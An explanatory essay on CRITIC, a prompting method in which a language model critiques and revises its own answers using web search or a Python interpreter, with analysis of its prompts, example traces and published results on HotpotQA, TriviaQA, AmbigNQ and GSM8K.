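# CRITIC prompts: having a language model criticise its own answer and check it with external tools

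## The idea of a critique checked by tools, and how to test it

CRITIC is a method of prompting a large language model (a program that produces text by continuing a prompt) to check and correct its own answers with external tools. The model answers a question, writes a critique of the answer while consulting a search engine or running code, and then answers again. The cycle can repeat a few times. The method requires no retraining because it works entirely through the text the model reads and writes. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, introduced it in *CRITIC*. They tried it on factual questions, mathematical word problems and offensive text, and found gains on most of them. Those gains have several possible causes, and it matters which one is responsible because writing a critique takes time and computation that could go into a second search or a fresh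 attempt.

A language model answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. It may lack a fact, reproduce an outdated one or make a reasoning error, and the text is equally fluent in every case. Gou and colleagues give the example of a question about whom Matt Groening named Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, after. The sample answer is Milhouse Van Houten, a childhood friend of Groening's. The character was actually named after Richard Milhous Nixon, and Milhouse Van Houten is the character's own full name.

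Asking the model to review its own answer may not fix a mistake, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the review. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask, if a model can correct itself, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" They argue that a request for review only lengthens the prompt. It adds no information about Milhouse or Groening, and it may push the model off a good answer by hinting that something is wrong.

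Those verdicts can be poor. Gou and colleagues had the early 2023 version of ChatGPT judge whether its own answers were true. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on several documents, 54% of its judgments were correct. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, 83.8% were correct, which is lower than the 86.4% scored by a rule that accepts every answer.

However, Huang and colleagues assume that the first answer is already about the best the model can give to that prompt, which can be wrong when checking an answer is far easier than producing one. For example, finding values of true and false that satisfy a long logical formula can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed set of values takes one pass through the formula. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models revise their answers to such problems with no outside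 help, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Gains on their other tasks were smaller and less even. So whether a second look helps depends partly on the task, and a question like the one about Milhouse is poorly suited to it because rereading cannot supply a name that the model cannot recall.

### Prompts and scores

CRITIC uses few-shot prompting, in which a few solved examples are placed before the new problem and the model continues in the same form. The examples show an answer, a critique and a corrected answer.

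*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain of thought, in which the examples in the prompt include intermediate reasoning and the model writes out its own steps before answering. In the stock example, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. The steps are 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) has the model write a short program instead, here one line that computes 5 + 2 * 3, and an interpreter runs it. This prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't help if the model has misread the problem.

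For questions with short answers, researchers mostly report two scores. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals a reference answer once capitals, punctuation and articles are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

$$F1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

where *P* is the collection of words in the model's answer and *G* the collection in the reference. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark that uses both scores, mentions the pair "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Without its article the longer phrase has four words, two of which the shorter one shares, so F1 is 4/6, or about 0.67. Exact match is zero. A few points of exact match can therefore reflect wording and nothing else.

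Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used Wikipedia to build HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 question-answer pairs. Its questions are multi-hop, meaning that answering one requires combining facts from two or more sources.

### Where the feedback comes from

CRITIC appeared within months of several other methods that revise a model's output. CRITIC and these methods differ mainly in where their feedback comes from.

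In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with no outside information. The method did well on tasks such as making a reply in a conversation more engaging. On school mathematics it gained at most 0.2 percentage points, understandably, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good.

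In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) have the model write a reflection after a failed attempt, a short text on what went wrong, and read it before trying again. Gou and colleagues class Reflexion with Self-Refine as a method whose feedback comes from the model itself. The model does write the reflection, but something else has to establish that the attempt failed. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one and let the model retry only when the answer was wrong. This is an oracle setting, a test in which the correct answers decide which outputs get revised. In a text game about household chores, they also used a hand-written rule that called for a reflection when the model kept repeating an action or had taken more than 30 actions.

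In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) check a finished passage against retrieved documents. They have a model write search queries about the passage, compare the passage with the results, and edit it where the two disagree. In one example, the passage says that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils every 45 minutes. A retrieved article gives about two hours, so the model changes that figure and leaves the rest alone. Gao and colleagues aim only for text that a source supports, and they point out that a supported claim can still be false.

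CRITIC takes a similar approach to RARR but can use a wider range of tools. Any tool that accepts text and returns text will work, such as a search engine for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics, or an automatic toxicity scorer for offensive language.

The phrase "critique before acting" needs some care as a description of CRITIC, because it fits ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) at least as well. In CRITIC, the act is the revised answer. The model writes a first answer, critiques it, calling tools as part of the critique, and then revises it. ReAct has no first answer to criticise. The model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it can answer. A thought might say what to look up next or what the last search found. Yao and colleagues also tested an "Act" prompt, which keeps the tool calls and removes the thoughts.

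Gou and colleagues modelled their prompts on ReAct's, so transcripts of the two can look alike, but a critique is about an answer that already exists. Even a wrong answer can be useful because it gives the model something to search for. If the answer says that Groening had a childhood friend called Milhouse Van Houten, searching for that name is a fairly quick way to find out that it belongs to the cartoon.

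### Three ingredients, four conditions

Suppose the model changes its answer to Nixon after one round of CRITIC. The tool feedback may have caused the change, if a search result contained Nixon's name. The critique may have caused it by pointing out that the first answer names the character after himself, which requires no search. Or the model might have reached Nixon just by trying again. Comparing scores before and after the round doesn't distinguish between these causes.

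To pull the ingredients apart, one can cross the critique with the tool and give the model a second attempt in every condition.

| | No tool | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Plain retry: the model answers the question afresh. Nearest existing runs: repeated chain of thought | The model reads search results or program output and answers again, with no written assessment. Nearest existing runs: Act and ReAct |
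| Critique | The model criticises its answer from its own resources and revises. Existing runs: CRITIC without its tool, Self-Refine | The model criticises its answer with tool feedback and revises. Existing run: CRITIC |

The score is $A_{ct}$ with critique and tool, $A_t$ with the tool alone, $A_c$ with the critique alone and $A_0$ with a plain retry. The critique adds $A_{ct} - A_t$ when the model has a tool and $A_c - A_0$ when it doesn't. These two gains may differ a lot, because a critique might be useless by itself and still help a model make sense of a confusing search result. If a further run stops at the first answer and scores $A_1$, retrying alone adds $A_0 - A_1$.

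The published experiments cover some cells of this table better than others. Gou and colleagues covered the row with a critique by running CRITIC both in full and with the model inventing its own "evidence" in place of search results. For a tool without a critique, they used ReAct, but ReAct writes thoughts and doesn't revise an earlier answer, so it differs from CRITIC in more than the missing critique. Act is a closer comparison, though it also has no earlier answer to revise.

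Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with plain retries by sampling several new chains of thought and keeping whichever scored best against the correct answer. Users can't do this because they don't have the correct answer. Gou and colleagues also ran self-consistency, a practical substitute that samples a number of chains of thought (ten, for the OpenAI models) and takes the most common final answer.

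The critique's effect is also hard to isolate because in CRITIC the critique contains the search queries, so deleting it changes what the search returns. A clean test would save the search results from a CRITIC run and show them to the model without the critique. Gou and colleagues' comparisons don't include this test, so we can't tell from their results alone how much the critique adds to the evidence.

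### A fair starting point

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, argues that research on self-correction had treated three separate questions as one. Can a model improve its best first answers by itself? Can it improve them with outside information? Are the final answers better than those other methods produce?

Kamoi and colleagues require that a test of whether correction improves an answer start from the best first answer the model can produce with everything available to the correction step, including tools. Otherwise, the correction may only be making up for a disadvantage that the experimenter imposed on the first answer.

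Huang and colleagues give an example without tools. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67% on a task that requires writing text that covers a long list of concepts. Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. The first answers then scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

The same reasoning applies to search. If a model answers from memory and may search only while correcting, the search alone can improve the final answer, even if the critique contributes nothing. Searching at the start might have done as well. Kamoi and colleagues call RARR's design unfair for this reason. They accept the use of a code interpreter to correct programs because they see no easy way for an interpreter to improve the first program. A model that runs a draft and looks at the output before committing to it is arguably already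 correcting. In CRITIC's mathematics experiments, the first answer is a program of thought, so the interpreter does the calculation from the start.

When CRITIC is compared with other methods, a weak first answer is acceptable because only the final result counts. The other methods must be strong and have a comparable budget, since the budget can change which method comes out ahead. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which several copies of a model debate a mathematics problem. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

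Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could correct themselves when reliable outside feedback was available, but that prompting alone had not been enough except on unusually suitable tasks. They considered the comparison with other methods still open. Newer results from Stav and colleagues bear on what a model can do alone, but they don't settle that comparison, because they compare revision, which takes two or three calls to the model, with a single answer.

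CRITIC's own experiments are mixed by this standard. On factual questions, the main runs start from a chain of thought written without any search, so the objection to RARR seems to apply to them too. But Gou and colleagues also applied CRITIC to answers that ReAct had already found by searching. That version comes much closer to the fair start that Kamoi and colleagues ask for, and it better shows whether correction adds anything once the model has had access to the search engine.

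## How a CRITIC prompt works, step by step

CRITIC needs an answer to work on, and any other prompt can supply one. From there, the model alternates between criticising the current answer and writing a new one. In the notation of Gou and colleagues, the procedure is

$$\hat{y}_0 \sim P_M(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x)$$

$$c_i \sim P_M(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat{y}_i,\; T)$$

$$\hat{y}_{i+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat{y}_i \oplus c_i)$$

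Here *x* is the question, *M* is the model and ℘ is the prompt, which consists mainly of solved examples. The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. $P_M(\cdot \mid z)$ is the probability distribution over everything the model might write after reading *z*, and ∼ means that the next piece of text is sampled from that distribution. The model's successive answers are $\hat{y}_0$, $\hat{y}_1$ and so on, *T* is the set of tools, and $c_i$ is the critique of the answer $\hat{y}_i$.

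The three lines give the first answer, the critique and the revised answer. If the model concludes in $c_i$ that $\hat{y}_i$ is correct, the run stops and returns $\hat{y}_i$. Otherwise the cycle repeats, up to *n* rounds. A run that uses up its rounds returns $\hat{y}_n$ without checking it.

The tools appear only in the line for the critique, so the model can't search while it revises and has to rely on what $c_i$ contains. Earlier critiques aren't carried forward either. In the second round, the model sees the revised answer but not the evidence that led to it, so a fact from the first round's searches is kept only if the model copied it into the new answer.

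The notation slightly simplifies the procedure. The symbol ℘ covers two prompts, one with examples of answering and another with examples of criticising and revising. The model writes the critique and the revised answer as one continuous text, because the examples run straight from critique to revised answer.

### Evidence from the tool, verdict from the model

The symbol $c_i$ includes the model's search queries and the search results, as well as the model's comments on them. When the model writes a query, the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the result in after the query, and the model continues writing from there.

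The tool contributes only the results. A search engine returns a passage from a web page and leaves open whether the passage supports the answer. A Python interpreter returns an error message or a number, and it has no correct number to compare with its own. The model has to read the result and write the verdict, and it can get this wrong even when the tool has worked perfectly. (The toxicity version is an exception, because the scorer's number goes into a fixed sentence and the model writes no assessment.)

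### The prompt for factual questions

The critique of a factual answer begins after the line "What's the problem with the above answer?" This wording implies that there is a problem, which is the kind of hint Huang and colleagues worry about. The solved examples partly counteract it. In the first of the three that Gou and colleagues print, the answer is right, and the model repeats it word for word after checking it.

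The critique has two parts, each with its own heading. Under "Plausibility", the model checks whether the answer is the right kind of thing, such as a year when the question asks for a year. This check requires no search, and it is very weak. "Milhouse Van Houten", for example, would pass because it is a name. Every answer passes in the three printed examples and in the five question-answering traces that the paper reproduces, so they provide no evidence that the check ever catches an error.

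The model does most of its checking under "Truthfulness". It first searches for the question itself, often only on Wikipedia, and comments on the results. It then turns the proposed answer into a statement and searches for that. If the matter is still unclear, it can search again. The model ends the critique with a verdict, then writes out the question again, followed by the words "Here's the most possible answer:" and a new chain of thought.

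Searching for the model's proposed answer tests that answer and lets the query include names that the question may lack. A search for the question itself can turn up an answer unrelated to the model's first guess. The ReAct prompts that Gou and colleagues wrote include the same three questions as these examples, with many of the same search results, so comparing the two sets shows the difference.

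One question is about the year "Maurice" won the National Hockey League's award for the player most valuable to his team. The ReAct example takes three searches to find the answer, 1947. The CRITIC example takes two, because the proposed answer already names Maurice Richard and the Hart Memorial Trophy, and searching for that statement finds the confirmation directly.

The other two examples start from wrong answers, with mixed results. For a question about which car part Prince Henry of Prussia developed, the proposed answer is the spark plug. Searching for it brings up an article on the spark plug's inventors that doesn't help answer the question, and the CRITIC example needs four searches where the ReAct example needs two. For a question about who played Wilma's mother in the film of *The Flintstones*, the proposed answer is Elizabeth Perkins, who played Wilma. But a search for Perkins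 in the mother's role brings up the cast list, which shows that Elizabeth Taylor played the mother. A third search only confirms this. Researchers prepared these examples by hand, so they don't measure how many searches CRITIC saves or wastes, but they suggest that a wrong guess is useful mainly when it is close to the right answer.

### Settings for search

The search tool queries Google, opens the top result, finds the part of the page that matches Google's preview text, and returns at most 400 characters. Gou and colleagues allowed up to seven interactions with the tool, so the model receives at most 2,800 characters, or perhaps 450 words, in short excerpts rather than whole articles. They chose Google over retrieval software built for a particular dataset, which might have scored higher, because they wanted a tool that would also work for other questions.

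Web pages and search rankings change, which makes these experiments hard to repeat. Gou and colleagues therefore stored about 9 GB of queries and results between January and April 2023. They also used greedy decoding in all the question-answering runs, so the model always chose the most likely next piece of text.

In the experiments, a run has at most three rounds of correction and ends early if the answer stays the same for two consecutive corrections. The algorithm instead stops after a single favourable verdict. Because the experiments' rule requires at least two rounds, stopping early saves at most one.

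The second confirmation may not add much evidence, either. If the model repeats its answer and reasoning word for word, the next round starts from the same text as the previous one. With greedy decoding and stored search results, the model should then write the same critique again. The two rounds are independent checks only if the text changed between them.

### The screenwriter of *Evolution*

In one of the traces that Gou and colleagues print, the model answers a multi-hop question: which screenwriter with a credit for the film *Evolution* also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni? In its first answer, the model correctly identifies the Cage and Leoni film as *The Family Man*, then gives David Diamond as the screenwriter. This answer passes the plausibility check because it is a name.

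The model next searches for the question. The result, from the Wikipedia article on David Weissman, provides a second candidate and credits the *Evolution* screenplay to Diamond, Weissman and Don Jakoby. The model comments that Weissman co-wrote a film with Cage and Leoni. This is true, but the passage as printed doesn't mention Cage, Leoni or *The Family Man*.

The model then searches for the statement that Diamond co-wrote *The Family Man*. The search returns a page about the film that describes Diamond and Weissman as long-standing writing partners, and the model concludes that they wrote the film together. Its first answer had named only Diamond. The model decides that the answer "needs major revision" and changes it to David Weissman, which is the reference answer. Exact match rises from 0 to 1, and F1 rises from 0.5 to 1 because only "David" in the first answer had matched the reference.

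However, Diamond and Weissman wrote both films together, so Diamond was a correct answer too. Gou and colleagues present the trace as a case of correcting untruthful facts, but only the reasoning, which had left out a co-author, needed correcting. The two search results support both men equally well, so a careful reader would have kept Diamond or given both names.

It's unclear why the model switched to Weissman. The title of the Wikipedia article may have prompted the change, or the opening line of the critique may have, because Weissman is the obvious alternative once Diamond is in doubt. The trace illustrates well how the searches and comments fit together, but it is scored as a repair in the dataset even though the model replaced one correct answer with another.

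### The prompt for programs

For a mathematics problem, the first program stores its result in a variable called `answer`. After the Python interpreter runs the program, the software adds two lines below the code. One shows that the program finished or gives the error it produced, such as an undefined variable or a timeout. The other shows the value of `answer`. The model then reads "What's the problem with the above code?" and writes its critique.

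If the program produced a number, the model starts its critique by considering whether the number is reasonable. For example, a count of people should be whole and a price should be positive. The model then copies out the program a few lines at a time and comments on whether each part matches the problem. If the program crashed, the model starts from the error message instead. In both cases, it then writes a new program after the words "Here's a better solution:".

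The prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contains four solved examples:

| Problem | Output of the first program | Fault that the critique finds | Answer from the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly wages and taxes for six employees | 22,000 | None | 22,000 |
| Number of pigs on a farm | Error: undefined variable | The program uses the number of cows before calculating it | 30 |
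| Pieces of pizza left over | −4 | The program takes each person's share from all four pizzas | 6 |
| Cheapest flour for 12 loaves | 48 | The program treats 12-pound bags as 10-pound bags and buys fractions of a bag | 50 |

In the farm and pizza problems, the fault is clear from the interpreter's output. But in the flour problem, the output is $48, which is a reasonable price, as the model notes in its critique. The model finds the mistakes only when it reads through the program. Tommy, a baker, needs 48 pounds of flour, and the program has him buy 4.8 bags at $10 each when he would have to buy five. So the prompt also demonstrates criticism that doesn't depend on the tool.

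In the example about wages, the first program is correct. The critique describes every step as correct, but adds that the code could be "more concise and easier to read". The replacement program is longer, with 14 lines of code instead of nine, excluding comments, and it calculates the same $22,000.

All four examples therefore end with a new program, including the one where nothing was wrong. In the algorithm, approval ends the run, but a model that imitates the examples will approve a program and then write another anyway. In the experiments, the new program counts. On mathematics, CRITIC runs for up to four rounds and stops early only if the calculated result stays the same for two consecutive revisions.

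The new program can also differ from the old one by chance. Gou and colleagues used greedy decoding for the first program but random sampling for the corrections, so that the model wouldn't get stuck in a loop. They set the sampling parameter *p* to 0.5, which usually means that the model draws each piece of text from the most likely options that together make up half of the probability. Every correction round therefore includes something close to a plain retry. The main difference is that the prompt also contains the old program and its critique.

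In one trace from the CRITIC paper, the model corrects a wrong answer even though its critique found no error. The task is to find what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop. The class has 20 students, of whom 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. The first program subtracts both percentages from 100 and gets 55%. In its critique, the model notes that 55 lies between 0 and 100, goes through the program line by line and concludes that it is correct. It then writes a "better solution" that counts the students in each group and gets the correct answer, 60%.

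Under the algorithm's stopping rule, this run would have returned 55. The interpreter had reported no error and the model's verdict was wrong, so the correct answer seems to have come from the second attempt rather than the critique. The trace can't rule out that working through the problem line by line helped the model set up the new program properly, even though it missed the mistake. Gou and colleagues class the run as a failure because of the wrong verdict, but its answer would still raise CRITIC's score. Rewriting a program in this way could also break one that was already correct.

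The prompt for factual questions doesn't have this feature to the same degree. It also asks for an answer again in every round, but in its one example with a correct answer, the model keeps that answer. A comparison with plain retries is therefore especially important for the mathematics results.

### Time, examples and the choice of tool

Each round has to wait for the one before it, so the extra time grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Gou and colleagues estimate that correcting a program twice adds about twice the time of the original program-of-thought run. That estimate seems rather low for examples like the one about wages, where the model copies out the whole program, comments on it and writes a longer one in a single round. They also report that two or three rounds bring most of the benefit, so users don't need to run many.

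The CRITIC paper points out that other methods also trade time for accuracy, and that self-consistency can take dozens of samples or more. But those samples are independent, so a user with enough computing power can generate them all at once. CRITIC's rounds have to run in sequence, and within each round the model must wait for the results of every search.

The tools cost nothing in these experiments because Gou and colleagues scraped Google's results with their own software and ran the interpreter locally. The language models weren't free, and they tested only 500 questions from each question-answering dataset because their budget was limited.

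Later studies have measured similar methods more thoroughly than CRITIC itself. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) timed correction methods on three models from 2024 and found that they generally took longer than a plain prompt or a chain of thought. Their more detailed figures, for a set of competition mathematics problems, leave out CRITIC. RARR made two calls to the model per problem and a version of Reflexion with tools made four, compared with one for a chain of thought. Yet RARR used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the chain of thought, averaging 533 against 1,804. So a user can't predict what a correction method will cost from the number of calls alone, and CRITIC's cost would depend heavily on how much the model writes in each critique.

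Someone also has to write complete examples for each task's prompt, showing a first answer, tool results, comments and a revision. Gou and colleagues say this takes about as much effort as writing prompts for ReAct or program of thought. They used the same prompts for all their models and warn that different examples might change the results. The examples are long, and the model has to process them again with each new problem.

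The experiments don't test how to choose a tool, a decision that a user would often face. Gou and colleagues fixed the tool for each task in advance to keep the evaluation simple, though they note that a model could learn from examples to choose its own tool for each question. On a HotpotQA question about which of two musical acts had more instruments per person, the model could therefore look up the line-ups but had to work out the ratios without a code interpreter.

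## Multi-hop and factual questions checked by web search

In 2023, Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC on 500 questions from each of three datasets. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and AmbigNQ contains ambiguous factual questions with several accepted answers each.

They ran two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (in the version called gpt-3.5-turbo) and text-davinci-003, and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All five are far behind current models, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing one condition with another. On HotpotQA, the exact-match scores in percent were:

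| Condition | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 32.7 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 29.5 |
| Self-consistency | 35.8 | 34.9 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| CRITIC without its tool | 33.1 | 34.9 | 22.6 | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| ReAct | 39.1 | 34.9 | 20.6 | 26.5 | 29.3 |
| ReAct, then CRITIC | 37.9 | 37.3 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 36.9 |
| CRITIC | 40.3 | 38.7 | 28.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 |
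| CRITIC, oracle setting | 44.3 | 43.1 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 39.5 |
| Best of several fresh chains of thought | 42.0 | 40.3 | 30.2 | 36.3 | 44.2 |

The last two rows depend on knowing the correct answers.

CRITIC scored 4.8 to 8.0 points higher than a single chain of thought with every model. Without the search engine, the same prompt changed the exact-match score by −1.4 to +1.5 points. ChatGPT's F1 rose by 3.3 points without search, but its exact match rose by only 0.4, so some revised answers moved closer to the reference wording without matching it.

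The gains on AmbigNQ were mostly larger, at 5.8 to 13.0 points. On TriviaQA they ranged from 1.5 to 6.0.

### Sampling error and broken answers

With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score by a couple of points. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 2.2 points when *p* is 0.4 and *n* is 500. Comparing two methods is a bit more precise than this suggests, because both answer the same questions. If exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the questions and their scores differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$. Gou and colleagues don't report *d*. But if two methods disagreed on even a tenth of the questions, the error would be about 1.4 points. With ChatGPT, CRITIC's lead of 1.2 points over ReAct amounts to six questions and could easily be luck. Its lead of 7.6 points over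 chain of thought is much harder to explain that way.

The LLaMA-2 scores are less reliable. Most of them are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, since 500 would give multiples of 0.2. With 200 questions, the standard error would be roughly three points. Gou and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in May 2023, before Meta released LLaMA-2, so they must have added these runs later, possibly with fewer questions.

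In the LLaMA-2 7B results, the oracle run also scored slightly below the ordinary one. An oracle run makes the same corrections to wrong answers as an ordinary run and leaves right ones alone, so with greedy decoding it should never score lower. I therefore wouldn't read much into small differences between the LLaMA-2 runs.

The gap between the oracle run and the ordinary run also gives a rough count of the right answers that CRITIC spoils. With ChatGPT on HotpotQA, the oracle run gained 11.6 points over the first answers, all from wrong answers that became right. The ordinary run gained only 7.6, so it lost about 4.0 points by changing answers that had been right. CRITIC therefore corrected about 17% of the wrong answers (its fix rate) and spoiled about 12% of the right ones (its break rate). These are estimates, since the ordinary run can also fix an answer in one round and spoil it in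 the next.

If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate, the gain is

$$f(1-a) - ba$$

On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's rates were both better: it fixed about 30% of wrong answers and broke 8% of right ones. But 72.9% of its first answers were already right, so the fixes added 8.0 points and the breakages removed 5.8, for a net gain of 2.2. A critic with the same rates would help less if more of the first answers were right, and beyond some point it would lower accuracy.

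### Searching without a critique

With ChatGPT on HotpotQA, CRITIC scores 7.6 points higher than chain of thought, and ReAct, which uses search without the critique, scores 6.4 points higher. Taken alone, these results suggest that most of CRITIC's gain comes from search and little from the critique.

The other models' results don't fit this account. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 1.2 points higher than chain of thought with text-davinci-003 and 2.0 points higher with the 13B model, but lower with the other two. CRITIC beat ReAct by 3.8 points with text-davinci-003 and by 6.0 to 8.2 points with the LLaMA-2 models. On TriviaQA, ReAct never beat chain of thought. Searching with ReAct lowered ChatGPT's score from 72.9% to 63.7% and the 70B model's from 69.5% to 58.0%.

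With ReAct, access to a search engine makes the models worse at trivia. They could already answer most of these questions from memory, and the search tool returns at most 400 characters from a single page, so a model that would have answered correctly can end up relying on a poor excerpt instead. CRITIC starts with the answer from memory and changes it only after a check. Gou and colleagues explain CRITIC's lead in much the same way, crediting the combination of the model's own knowledge with outside feedback.

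If that is right, though, the advantage could come from the prompt containing the model's answer from memory alongside the search results, rather than from the critique. The 2023 experiments can't settle this, because none of them included a test with both the answer and the search results but no critique.

Self-consistency, which samples repeated answers without searching, also came close to CRITIC or beat it in three of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It beat CRITIC on TriviaQA with ChatGPT (75.4% against 75.1%) and with the 13B model (64.7% against 57.5%). On HotpotQA with the 70B model, it reached 36.0%, half a point below CRITIC. CRITIC led by more than half a point in the other 12 combinations.

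### Adding CRITIC to an answer found by searching

Running CRITIC on ReAct's answers is the fairer test of correction. The changes in exact match, in points, were:

| Dataset | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −1.2 | +2.4 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +7.6 |
| AmbigNQ | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| TriviaQA | +11.8 | +6.8 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

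Thirteen of the 15 changes are positive, so correction seems to help overall. The evidence is weakest for multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, the effect is negative for ChatGPT and positive for the other models, and only the 70B model's gain is clearly larger than the sampling error.

On TriviaQA, CRITIC's gains mostly recover what the models lost by using ReAct instead of a plain chain of thought. ChatGPT gains 11.8 points but finishes only 2.6 above its chain-of-thought score, and the 70B model gains 3.0 but remains 8.5 below its own. A CRITIC round ends with a new chain of thought, which gives the model another chance to answer from memory, and perhaps that alone would have recovered much of the loss.

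CRITIC also lets a model that has finished with ReAct search Google again, with different queries, and then answer again. No condition in the experiment lets the model search again without writing a critique, so the gains in the table can't be divided among the extra evidence, the assessment and the additional attempt.

Starting with a better answer didn't reliably lead to a better final one. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT's ReAct answers scored 6.4 points higher than its chain-of-thought answers before correction but 2.4 points lower afterwards. Four of the five models did better on HotpotQA when CRITIC started from chain-of-thought answers, which came from memory. This may be because an answer from memory is at least somewhat independent of the search results used to check it, whereas a second search may only return the page that misled the model the first time.

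### Correcting an answer or picking from fresh ones

Gou and colleagues tried to isolate the value of critiques by comparing oracle CRITIC with the best of *n* fresh chains of thought. They don't give a separate value of *n* for this test, but they use the same letter for the number of correction rounds, which was three.

Across the three datasets, oracle CRITIC's lead in exact match averaged 4.5 points with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 with ChatGPT. The CRITIC paper concludes that critiques provide usable suggestions and evidence that help the new answer avoid the old mistakes.

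The results for LLaMA-2 are more mixed. On HotpotQA, the fresh answers scored higher with all three sizes, by 1.6, 3.8 and 4.7 points. On AmbigNQ, oracle CRITIC scored higher with every model, by 5.6 to 8.8 points. On TriviaQA, the results went both ways, including a loss of 15.5 points with the 13B model. That loss is so different from the other results that something may have gone wrong in that run.

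Even the wins are weak evidence about the critique itself, because oracle CRITIC could search and the fresh chains of thought couldn't. Search results alone might explain why it did so well on AmbigNQ. The HotpotQA losses are more informative, because the LLaMA-2 models did worse with the search engine, the critique and several attempts than with several attempts alone.

Comparing CRITIC with the best of several sampled answers favours the baseline, because varied answers, even ones that differ only in wording, are more likely to include an exact match to the reference. CRITIC's question-answering runs produced less variety because they used greedy decoding and stopped when the answer no longer changed.

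### Which errors remain

To see what kinds of mistakes remained, Gou and colleagues manually sorted a random sample of HotpotQA failures, meaning answers with an F1 of 0.6 or less.

| Cause of the failure | Chain of thought | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (wrong facts, misread evidence or inconsistency) | 36% | 7% |
| Faulty reasoning | 5% | 10% |
| Answer to a different question | 9% | 7% |
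| Refusal for lack of evidence | 2% | 12% |
| Empty or unfinished answer | 18% | 5% |
| Right first answer changed to a wrong one | – | 10% |
| Acceptable answer that doesn't match the reference | 20% | 37% |
| Wrong reference answer | 9% | 10% |
| Outdated reference answer | 0% | 2% |

The fall in hallucinations is the clearest result, but these figures are shares of failures, not of all answers. If we use ChatGPT's exact-match scores for a rough conversion, hallucinations would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 4%, while refusals would rise from 1% to 7% and reasoning errors from 3% to 6%. Spoiled answers would make up about 6%, roughly in line with the 4 points estimated from the oracle run.

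Some of the refusals are better for the user than the wrong answers they replace. When asked how many of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics went to Americans, the model first answered 22, but the reference answer is 21. After five searches turned up nothing on the subject, the model replied that it didn't know, which scores zero, the same as the wrong answer.

Problems with the reference answers or the scoring accounted for 49% of CRITIC's remaining failures, compared with 29% for chain of thought. This share naturally grows as a method removes real mistakes, but CRITIC can also lower an answer's score by making it more complete. In one trace, the model was asked who leads the fire service in Hertfordshire, England. It found that the chief in its first answer, Darryl Keen, had left in July 2021, and it gave both Keen and the successor, Alex Woodman, with dates. The reference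 answer was still Keen, so exact match was zero and F1 fell to 0.33. CRITIC's real improvement is probably larger than its exact-match scores suggest, though the researchers were judging their own method's answers.

The cases where the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one are harder to excuse. One clumsily worded question asks in what city the Tennessee Volunteers football team "plays as a member for a conference". The model first answers Birmingham, which is correct because the Southeastern Conference has its headquarters there. A search for the question brings up the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, and a search for the answer confirms that the conference is in Birmingham. The model then rejects Birmingham as the answer to a different question and changes its answer to Knoxville.

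Both search results were accurate, and the one about the proposed answer supported it directly. The model had misread the question, and further searching was unlikely to fix that. Exact match doesn't show that the answer got worse, because the reference is "Birmingham, Alabama" and the earlier answer, "Birmingham", had already scored zero.

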